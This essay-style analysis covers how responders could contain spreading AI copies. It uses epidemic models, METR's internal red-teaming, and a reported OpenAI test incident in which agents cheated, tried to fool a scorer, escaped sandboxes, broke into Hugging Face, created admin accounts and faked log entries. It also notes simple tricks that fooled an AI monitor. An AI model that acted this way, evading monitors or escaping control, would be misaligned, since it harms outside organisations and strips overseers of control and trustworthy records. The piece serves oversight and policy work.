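AI copies should spread more slowly than Code-Red, since each has to move a large file and find hardware that can run it. In the self-replication experiment, three successive copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each. The researchers chose targets with a deliberate weakness and no layers of defence. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, they built a public simulator of what would happen if agents spread just as effectively in the real world. The outcome depends heavily on how many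 real machines are as weak as the test targets and powerful enough to host a copy.

### Outbreaks that settle at a low level

The email-borne viruses of the 1990s spread more slowly than Code-Red but were persistent. In *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani analysed records of 814 viruses from 1996 to 2000. Antivirus software was usually available within days or weeks of the first report of a virus. Yet the strains that survived the first two months had typical lifetimes of about seven months if they infected program files, and about 14 months if they infected documents or the part of a disk that starts the computer. Most of them only ever reached a tiny fraction of computers.

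Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani explained both facts by the shape of the network. In their model, a healthy machine linked to an infected one catches the infection at rate ν. Infected machines recover at rate δ and can then catch it again. The effective spreading rate is λ = ν/δ. If all machines have similar numbers of links, an infection dies out when λ is below a certain threshold. In a scale-free network, where a few hubs have vastly more links than the average machine, the threshold disappears, so the infection persists however low λ is if the network is large enough.

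That sounds like an argument for hunting down every copy, but the model also gives the share of machines that stay infected when λ is small:

ρ ≈ 2e^(−1/mλ).

Here ρ is the infected share, e is about 2.718, and m is the number of links each machine makes when it joins the network, which was three in the simulations. At λ = 0.1, about 7% of machines stay infected. If responders clean machines twice as fast, λ falls to 0.05 and the infected share drops to about 0.25%, less than a twenty-fifth of what it was, though they never finish cleaning.

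The threshold vanishes only in some networks. In *Epidemic dynamics and endemic states in complex networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani found the ordinary threshold in networks where hubs, the machines with very many links, are extremely rare. If the share of machines with k links is proportional to k^−γ, the threshold disappears when γ is between 2 and 3. According to *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks*, epidemics behave as they do on ordinary networks only when γ is above 4. Defenders can also target hubs. A survey, *Analyzing and Modeling Real-World Phenomena with Complex Networks* (2007), cites a model in which immunising 20% of the hubs prevented infection.

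A replicator that attacks random addresses would resemble Code-Red, while one that moves through shared accounts or messages between agents would depend more on hubs. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes experiments with attacks that pass from one AI agent to another. The most infectious 20% of infected agents caused 62% of the spread, and 43% infected no others, even counting only agents that had plenty of time to do so. Catching the most infectious fifth early would therefore prevent more of the spread than catching a random half.

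In the same experiments, R fell below one as uninfected agents ran out. A shortage of targets can also end the growth of AI copies, but this helps little if the copies already occupy every suitable machine. Defenders can create the shortage earlier by securing machines in advance. If each copy would make four others, defenders have to stop more than 75% of copies to end the growth. Once they have secured half the suitable machines, each copy makes only two others, and they have to stop just over half of the copies.

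Reinfection works against them. In its projection for a population of AI agents, *AgentWorm* (2026) assumes that clean-up reaches 5% of infected agents per cycle and that cleaned agents can catch the infection again. The infected share then settles at

1 − clean-up rate ÷ infection rate.

The infection rate was 21 to 32 times the clean-up rate, so 95% to 97% of agents would stay infected. Responders would have to clean roughly two-thirds to four-fifths of infected agents every cycle to end the outbreak by cleaning alone. Repairing the flaw in each agent as they cleaned it would lower that share, because the agent could not catch the same infection twice.

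Copies that adapt can make a failing response look successful. Suppose a population of 10,000 copies doubles every four days, and responders shut down 30% a day of those they can detect. A hundred have a trait that makes them undetectable, and their own copies inherit it. After 12 days the total has fallen to about 1,900. After 24 days it is back up to about 6,500, nearly all of them undetectable. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) compares this kind of selection to antibiotic treatment, which can clear susceptible bacteria while resistant strains survive.

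Cadotte also proves that the number of unauthorised copies can grow without limit even when each leaves fewer than one successor on average, if an expanding authorised population keeps producing more. A steady supply is enough to prevent extinction. If somebody releases 100 copies per generation and each leaves an average of 0.8 successors, the population settles at 500. EleutherAI, a research group, similarly distinguishes "leakage" from "propagation" in a model of uncooperative AI labour, and attributes almost all such behaviour today to leakage. If that also holds for unauthorised copies, responders would gain more by cutting off the supply than by tracking down the copies' descendants.

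### When harm depends on total computing power

Network operators could not eliminate every worm, but the internet kept working with a very large number of compromised machines. According to a post on their mailing list, *Santa Fe city government computers knocked out by worm*, administrators completely eradicated the 1988 Morris worm, but Code-Red and other later worms persisted. Internet providers came to treat worms as a capacity planning problem.

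They could do so because each infected machine did only limited harm. For an AI threat of this kind, let C be the total computing power the copies control and h the harm each unit of it does per day. The daily harm is h × C, so removing 90% of the computing power removes 90% of the harm. Responders do not have to reach a threshold for their work to be worthwhile.

Counting copies can mislead responders. Suppose ten copies on rented servers have 90% of the computing power, 990 copies on household devices share the rest, and harm is proportional to computing power. Stopping the ten would remove only 1% of the copies but prevent 90% of the harm. A progress report that counted copies would make stopping the other 990 look like a much greater success, even though it would prevent only 10% of the harm.

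Speed matters as well, because the harm adds up over time. If the copies' computing power grows at rate g and responders remove it at a faster rate r, the total harm before it is gone is

hC ÷ (r − g),

where C is the computing power at the start. With a doubling time of four days, removing 20% a day allows about ten times as much total harm as removing 50% a day, although both rates exceed the threshold.

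Assuming that harm falls in strict proportion to computing power may be too optimistic for difficult tasks such as hacking. McFadyen and colleagues measured how much results in their tests improved with each tenfold increase in tokens. If harm follows a similar curve, removing 90% of the copies' computing power reverses only one tenfold increase, and the copies may keep most of their ability.

Other harms need a minimum amount of computing power to happen at all. Training a successor is one example, and attacking all of a country's hospitals at once might be another. If the minimum is K, responders have to remove more than

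1 − K/C

of what the copies control. If the copies have 25,000 chips and need 10,000, removing slightly more than 60% is enough. Bostrom describes a similar threshold for people, in which civilisation is devastated only if half the world's population takes some slightly profitable but damaging action. Preventing that would not require stopping everybody.

This works only if the copies need the computing power all at once, since a patient system could otherwise finish the project slowly.

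Traits shared by the copies are more dangerous when harm requires many survivors than when a single miss is fatal. Suppose there are 1,000 equally powerful copies, harm requires more than 100 of them, and a search catches 95% on average. If the misses are independent, about 50 copies will survive, and the chance that more than 100 do is negligible. If shared traits cause the search to catch either all the copies or none, there is a 5% chance that all 1,000 survive.

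Responders also usually won't know how many copies are needed for a catastrophe. Bostrom estimates that, under similar uncertainty, halving the number of people willing to use a weapon of mass destruction might lower the risk by only 5% or 10%. Suppose a million AI copies are running and the number needed for a catastrophe could be anything from one to a million, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the population lowers the risk by about 5%, removing 90% lowers it by 17%, and removing 99.9% only halves it. When responders are this uncertain, they need a very large margin of safety before they can call a partial clean-up sufficient.

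One system can fit several of these cases, and then the strictest requirement applies. If copies multiply and any one of them could do irreversible harm, reducing their number helps, but leaving any survivors is still unacceptable.

| How the harm arises | What responders have to stop | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| One surviving copy is enough | Every copy; the chance of missing at least one is 1 − d^N | Catch all |
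| Copies multiply | More than 1 − 1/R of copies before they reproduce, or copies at a rate above ln 2 ÷ T | Catch enough, for as long as the copies can spread |
| Harm grows with total computing power | As much computing power as possible, largest holdings first | Catch enough |
| Harm begins only above a total K | More than 1 − K/C of the computing power | Catch enough, with a wide margin if K is uncertain |

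## Watching a few frontier systems closely

Catching every copy is most realistic while all of them run on machines that one developer controls. The developer knows where the machines are, and can see which accounts use the model and close those accounts. It can also delay a model's general release. Dario Amodei says Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but waited to release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Until then only selected partners could use them, according to a reply that the blogger thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

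Developers also keep records, so they can look for harm after it happens. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, the logs of what the company's models wrote and did, for signs that a model had reached the internet during tests. A simple scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. Nobody could run such a search on an open-weight model, because its transcripts are on the computers of whoever runs it.

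### How the US government switched off two models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both for all customers the same day, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). It did so to be sure of complying with the order, which applied even to foreigners living in the United States and working for Anthropic, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

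The government let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July.

This is good evidence that a government can end the public use of a centrally hosted model within a day, but weaker evidence about stopping a rogue AI. According to *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026), officials feared misuse by military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Anthropic cooperated, and neither model resisted. The company kept the weights, which is why it could bring the models back quickly. An order to close customers' accounts would not stop a model misbehaving inside the company, but it would take the model away from every legitimate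 customer, including any using it to defend their networks.

### What METR found inside four companies

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, examined AI misbehaviour inside developers in its first Frontier Risk Report, which covers February and March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information, such as how their staff used the models.

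METR investigated whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal one. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or made one that would survive a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

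METR had a modest motive in mind. Agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish the work or appear to finish it, but outside artificial scenarios METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain lasting power. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at one programming task once METR had made it hard enough. *Landmark new METR report* (Wiblin, 2026) suggests that an agent short of computing power might start a rogue deployment to get more of it for its task.

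To test whether an agent would have the opportunity, METR's David Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile Claude. Rein found that an agent with an employee's permissions could probably start an unmonitored job large enough to run about one copy of a frontier model. Simple tricks also reliably fooled the AI monitor that reviewed agents' activity, and Rein suspected that the monitoring system had between 5 and 20 other basic flaws.

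A real model would have been worse than Rein at evading the monitoring. Rein drew up 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies, and Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at telling them apart. METR found that the most advanced models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, and concluded that monitors would have caught Rein almost immediately if they could also have read Rein's notes. According to Wiblin, Rein estimated overall that Anthropic would catch a rogue Claude within days, or weeks at most.

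A delay of days is tolerable only if the system can't escape or do irreversible harm in the meantime. Escaping with its weights was harder than starting a hidden job, at least at Anthropic and OpenAI, where two people had to approve any access to the weights. Google DeepMind planned a similar rule. Wiblin knew of no such protection at Meta.

METR returned to the subject in October, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models acting on aims their developer did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and were not confident that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk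 if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

The review was light. It relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. The review's reasoning matters more than its verdict because the reason a system is safe affects whether the assurance applies to a more capable successor. It may apply if the system is safe because guards would catch it and those guards improve, but not if the system is safe because it is not yet good enough at hiding.

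### The Hugging Face incident

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, were supposed to be taking a test of how well they could attack software. OpenAI was running the test in July 2026 on two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that it had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent gets a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI ran the agents without the safeguards it uses on its public models, in sandboxes, which are closed environments meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another.

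Some of the tasks were impossible because the weakness could not be used to break in. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. All the agents could install software from the same internal store, and some discovered they could use it to leave messages for each other. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there.

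Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden data for any of the tasks. They did not just submit it, because they assumed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. Hundreds of them worked on fooling the scorer, and about 700 eventually joined an attack on Hugging Face, apparently to find out how the scorer worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never built this transcript check.

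The agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the software store. They then broke into Hugging Face using login details that other people had left exposed online and weaknesses in the company's own systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of the production systems that process Hugging Face's datasets and gained administrator control of a cluster of machines. They also obtained limited internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. Other agents took control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its products or its customers' data.

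OpenAI had several warnings, as its own chronology shows:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the software store; at around this time an OpenAI team notices messages between agents and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; responders trace it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken administrator control of the software store, and take it offline |
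| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is responsible |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate activity on its own network |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, informs Hugging Face and begins containment |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |
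| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and running of the main model involved |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version from the same family |

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face caught and contained the intrusion itself and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI owned the machines, the models and the logs, but according to Fortune (2026), it apparently did not know that its agents had attacked an outside company until Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

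Once OpenAI understood what had happened, central control helped because its staff did not have to negotiate with anybody or search for hidden machines. In the first hours of 20 July they closed the agents' message channels and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. But stopping every copy can be difficult even for a company searching its own computers. By 23 July the staff believed they had shut down every workload using that family of models, and six days later they found another version that was still available.

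### Negligence or a rogue AI

One view of the incident is that OpenAI was careless with a powerful tool and no AI went rogue. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, an essay by two writers on technology and the environment who claim no special expertise in AI, finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. It also describes how critics answer each frightening story about agents by blaming poor programming or bad security. Anthropic similarly told Congress in a letter that incidents involving its own models were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration. It later retreated from that letter, according to a list of criticisms that thezvi summarises.

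Plenty of evidence points to carelessness. OpenAI gave the agents impossible tasks, let them share one set of login details for the software store, and resumed testing two days after discovering that agents had taken the store over. But carelessness does not fully explain what the agents did. Wijk and colleagues quote reasoning in which agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined in anyway. Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, although every one that the investigators found was a small experiment.

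For several days these agents were rogue in the limited sense that they acted outside their developer's control. But the evidence suggests they had no ambitions of their own, since they were trying to pass a test.

The disagreement affects what a developer should do next. If negligence was the whole cause, better sandboxes would be enough. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, told Axios in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* that concentrating on sandboxes alone is a "losing battle", because agents with the same motivations will be much more capable in six months. That seems right but incomplete, because OpenAI also passed up a simpler remedy on 27 June, when its staff traced an alert to the test and let the test continue.

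The outside inquiry had limits. The investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI, which could redact anything not already public. They had agreed not to assess the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so they did not examine the charge of negligence. They could not question the main model involved because OpenAI had restricted access to it. The transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to analyse most of them.

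### When copies of one model fail together

The incident is the best evidence so far that copies of one model can misbehave together. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched did not, since only about 1,200 used the message board. But by the afternoon of 11 July, nearly all the agents then active on the board were taking part in the attack.

Suppose a developer runs n copies, and each misbehaves on a given day with probability p. Let ρ measure how strongly the behaviour of any two copies is linked, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always act alike. The average number misbehaving is np, and the standard deviation, a measure of how far a typical day strays from that average, is

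√(np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ)).

If 1,000 copies each have a 1% chance of misbehaving on a given day, about ten misbehave on an average day. If the copies are independent, the standard deviation is about 3, and a day with 100 misbehaving copies will practically never happen. If the correlation between copies (ρ) is 0.1, the average is still ten but the standard deviation is about 32, and the developer has to plan for a day with 100. A security team that has only seen isolated cases could easily be too small to handle that many.

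The copies' behaviour is correlated because they share weights, and communication strengthens the correlation. After one agent found valid Hugging Face login details and posted them, every other agent on the board could use them. Agents also divided up the work. Wijk and colleagues estimate that one coordinating agent sent about a tenth of all assignments during the periods when it was active. Keeping copies apart is therefore a safeguard in its own right. OpenAI's sandboxes failed to do this before they failed to keep the agents off the internet.

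Linked failures are worse when the monitor is another copy of the same model. Wiblin says that all AI companies monitor their models with their own models, because it is hard to get permission to use a competitor's. Wijk and colleagues saw the problem when they used GPT-5.6 Sol to read agents' transcripts. It often uncritically adopted the agent's point of view, and in one case its account did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. They found no sign that it had lied to them, but could not rule it out.

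Developers can check for this by planting examples of bad behaviour and seeing whether the monitor reports them. Wiblin said in May that companies were not yet doing so at scale, mostly because they did not think their models would collude. As with tests of ability, a model that recognised the planted examples could defeat the check.

Shared weights also help responders, who can suspect every copy as soon as one misbehaves. OpenAI stopped both the research model and the models derived from it, without waiting for each to do something wrong.

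### Internal use and concentrated power

When a few companies hold the most dangerous systems, the public can't see most of what those systems do. Anthropic does much of its work with models it has not released, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In informal polls and interviews, staff who used the most capable of these models said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) holds that misbehaving models are more likely to cause a catastrophe through use inside the company than through customers' use. Yet Wiblin points out that the transparency laws in California, New York and the European Union apply to a model only once its developer starts selling it.

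Outsiders see only as much as the developer allows. METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence the staff had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, since publishing the details might speed up the development that worries METR. But readers have to trust METR's judgement without being able to verify it, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics doubt whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. Anthropic has since promised six METR staff access similar to an employee's, but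 this is voluntary and Anthropic can withdraw it.

Concentration also gives a lot of power to whoever can switch the systems off. In June the Commerce Department took two widely used products off the market and then allowed them back. It was not immediately clear what changes or assurances had persuaded officials to lift the restrictions, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). A government could use the same power to punish a company it disliked or to favour a competitor. Amodei has argued for letting the government block releases, and some emergency power is hard to avoid if a model might do irreversible harm. Requiring officials to state their reasons within days, and to renew the order or let it lapse, would make abuse harder without slowing the first response.

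### Signs that close watch is failing

The delay between a harmful act and its discovery is probably the most useful thing to measure. It was about a week for OpenAI in July, but much longer elsewhere. Anthropic's first search for break-ins during tests covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. It missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth, from January 2026, which the company discovered only in August while preparing material for METR. The wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious, which suggests that such incidents are few but doesn't show that Anthropic notices them quickly. The company also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters for dangerous uses. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's own report, nobody at Anthropic had noticed the gap before, and the discovery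 led the company to revise its past assessment of chemical and biological risks for the worse.

Responders should also worry when staff explain alerts away. A test of hacking ability produces activity that looks like hacking, so the person on call in June had a ready innocent explanation. A rule could require that any agent found outside its permitted area be stopped until somebody has explained why it was there. This would waste some test runs, but it would also have halted ExploitGym two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

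How often a model oversteps matters too, even when each case does little damage. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the permitted scope in 9 of 43 test runs at AISI, affecting real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the test ran without the usual cyber safeguards, so the rate in ordinary use is presumably much lower. But a developer that expects one test run in five to go wrong needs people watching the runs as they happen.

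Other signs concern the models' abilities. METR's reassurance in the spring depended on agents being unable to tell good evasion strategies from bad ones and having to reason in writing that monitors could read. If a new model scores well above chance on Rein's 32 strategies, or can do hard tasks without written reasoning, that reassurance no longer applies to it. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model showed a hint of greater persistence when they found access material left by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator control, but they did not survive OpenAI's clean-up.

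A developer may also cross its own warning threshold without acknowledging it. Anthropic sets an early-warning threshold for models that can automate AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold.

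Even perfect monitoring of a few companies covers only the models those companies control. It is no longer enough once somebody steals the weights of a dangerous model, or once open-weight models catch up with that model.

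## Keeping dangerous models from spreading

Once a model is stolen or openly released, anyone who has the file can run it, and the company that made it can no longer switch off every copy. Governments have a much better chance of preventing this before the model exists, because a model that took 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, in Barnett's estimate, can run on a few. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as an open-weight model in July 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, its weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and running it takes at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or 64 or more to serve many users at once.

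A government that acts too late can't rely on deleting the model, because nobody can verify that every copy is gone. Barnett thinks even tamper-proof logs of the whole training run would not be enough, because someone could still extract the weights through a side channel, such as a chip's power use. This would be much easier for a developer than for a spy, since the chips are in the developer's own building. Barnett would therefore respond to a dangerous model by monitoring what its developer runs and watching for attempts to move the weights, though someone might have moved them before the monitoring began.

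### From the chip factory to the published file

For governments that want to halt development, Barnett proposes banning training runs above a set amount of computing power and moving all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. Governments would also track new chips from the factory, restrict research that undermines the ban, and let rival states check that they were complying. The last column of this table gives Barnett's ratings of how hard each possible failure would be to reverse, which cover theft and release together.

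| Chokepoint | Who can act | What evades it | Can a failure be reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production | The few countries with advanced chip factories or equipment makers | New factories elsewhere; a simpler way to make chips | With difficulty |
| Large data centres | Governments, chip sellers, cloud companies | Smuggled, stockpiled or military chips; tampering with monitors | Yes for tampering; with difficulty for untracked chips |
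| Training thresholds | The United States and China, with their allies | Training spread over small clusters; more efficient methods | With difficulty for spread-out training; almost impossible for better methods |
| Security of weights | The developer, with help from security agencies | Hackers, spies, employees | Almost impossible |
| Release of weights | The developer and its government | Developers in other countries | Almost impossible |

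Chip production is the easiest stage to watch. A small number of factories make nearly all high-end AI chips, and a handful of companies supply their specialised memory and the machines that print the circuits. New manufacturing processes have taken decades to mature, so governments would probably see a rival supply chain coming. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that sellers apply for a licence for each sale, naming the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Sales to buyers with a good record would not need an application if the buyers reported every resale or move.

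Chips that companies have already sold are harder to control. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, but the number of untracked chips matters more than their share of the total. If governments could account for 99% of 20 million chips, the missing 1% would be 200,000 chips, enough for two of the largest training runs in Barnett's range if somebody could gather them. Smugglers leave no sales records, and a government that expects a ban might stockpile chips in advance. Armed forces may also refuse to open their data centres to inspectors, although the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust.

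Hendrycks and colleagues propose comparing each owner's declared chips with what inspectors and tamper-evident cameras find, and using satellites to search for undeclared data centres. They would also update the chips' firmware, or built-in software. A chip can calculate its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by timing signals from several landmarks. This is usually enough to identify the country, and the chip could switch itself off if it was in the wrong one. Firmware could also let a chip connect only to others on an approved list, so that a buyer could not secretly link thousands of them. Hendrycks and colleagues expect these features to reduce, but not eliminate, the number of working smuggled chips. That could prevent a training run that needs 10,000 chips, but somebody could still run a model on eight.

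If monitoring inside a data centre fails, governments still know where the chips are, so Barnett rates this failure as reversible. Governments could demand to see every job, or cut power to the chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. Cutting the power would also end all legitimate use of existing models on those chips.

### How quickly a training threshold wears out

A threshold on training works only if dangerous models need more computing power than it allows and only monitored sites can supply that much. Distributed training, in which many small clusters work on one model over the internet, could make large training runs possible without large sites. Governments might respond by capping the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious data traffic. But a competent developer might be able to disguise the traffic, and each reduction in the cap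 would subject more ordinary owners to inspection.

Algorithmic progress is a more fundamental problem. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. A threshold set just low enough to catch a particular model today would have to fall to between a third and a sixtieth of its level to catch an equally capable one a year later.

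Suppose it takes 10,000 chips to train a model with some dangerous ability today. If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, the time in years until eight chips are enough is

t = ln(10,000 ÷ 8) ÷ ln g.

At a threefold yearly gain this is about 6.5 years, and at sixtyfold about 1.7 years. A government that needed three years to set up inspections would be ready well in time at the threefold rate but too late at the sixtyfold rate.

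The calculation assumes that the gain stays constant down to eight chips, that the model still fits in their memory, and that neither the chips nor the length of the training run changes. It also treats the number of chips as equivalent to computing power, which is what the estimates measure. Faster chips or a longer training run would shorten the wait. If the run were four times as long, eight chips would be enough after about 5.2 or 1.4 years, depending on the estimate. However, progress might slow once researchers had found the easier improvements.

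Nobody can withdraw a method once other researchers have learned it, and Barnett rates algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. The plan therefore includes limits on research. Governments could interview the relatively few people who can advance the frontier, and might notice if many of them disappeared into a secret programme. Interviews would be much less useful once AI systems could do the research themselves.

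A limit on how well models perform would not become outdated in the same way as a limit on computing power. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi quotes a METR employee who considers perplexity a much better measure than computing power alone, because greater efficiency accounts for a large part of recent progress. But perplexity covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a mass of text. OpenAI's figures show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A threshold based on perplexity would have missed most of the abilities OpenAI's models gained in between.

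According to Barnett's table, distributed training, algorithmic progress, tampering with monitors and losing track of chips can each lead directly to somebody developing a dangerous model, which can then be released. Governments therefore have to control every chokepoint before training, while a developer needs to get past only those in its way.

### Guarding the weights

After a model is trained, its developer is the main defence. It can give access only to staff who need it, vet employees and watch for insider threats, while security agencies can warn it about spies' methods. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest that companies announce hidden backdoors in their weights, truthfully or as a bluff, so that thieves hesitate to rely on a stolen model.

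They do not expect any of this to stop the most capable governments from stealing a model. Closing every route for espionage could take years and would drive away foreign researchers that American companies depend on. They would settle for security that defeats well-resourced terrorists and employees who want to release the weights on principle. They worry less about a rival superpower stealing a model than about the model being published, because publication would give it to people far more likely to build a biological weapon.

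This order of priorities makes sense for misuse, but less sense for a rogue AI. A government that steals a model may monitor it less closely than the developer did, and could lose control of it. Other countries could not then ask the developer to switch it off, and that government would have a motive to hide what had happened.

A single company can spread a dangerous model without any theft by publishing its weights. Hendrycks and colleagues want an international agreement, which they compare to the Biological Weapons Convention, against releasing the weights of models above certain thresholds, such as the ability of an expert virologist. The agreement would need China's support, because most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. There are some signs that China is interested. In October 2026 it published draft export controls on AI technology that generates malware and on AI tools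 that find security flaws, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

The time between the release of a closed model and that of an equally good open-weight model shows how long a restriction on access can last when some developers keep publishing weights. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's score on a combined index of tests to when the open-weight model was released. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had appeared. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

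Other measures give longer gaps. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index of general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in hacking at six to seven months in October. The post *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. One likely reason for the difference is that developers can tune a model to questions they have seen.

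All these figures start from the closed model's release, but Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. For example, Ergo matches Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, but Anthropic already had models of that class in February. If they were as capable then, the public could download an equivalent nine or ten months after the ability first existed, about four months longer than the published lag.

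The gap is also wider for people with ordinary hardware. Tom's Hardware reports that the best open-weight model that runs on one server scored 10 points below the top model on a general index, and the best that runs on a single chip scored 23 points below. But this gap is temporary. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics chips matched the frontier within a year or less.

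In the summer, the lag still made a real difference to hacking ability. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, and AISI had Kimi K3 attack The Last Ones, the simulated network of a small company. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 still got slightly further than Claude Opus 4.6, which came second in AISI's April results, although the test conditions may have differed. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

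### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer can also publish a model after weakening its most dangerous abilities. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training material and from the practice environments where the model learned by trial and error, but kept general programming. The model scored 81.0% on the company's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures.

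The removal roughly doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but left most of the ability in place. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot still published a model far better at hacking than the one it replaced. The method may be inherently limited. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the model as the same base as Kimi K3 with different later training. If so, filtering the later training would not erase what the base had already learned. Skill at programming probably also carries over to breaking programs.

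Removing an ability should still last longer than training a model to refuse, because restoring the ability takes suitable data and more computing power than removing refusals does. Moonshot has not shown how much more, which would be the most useful thing for it to measure before the next release.

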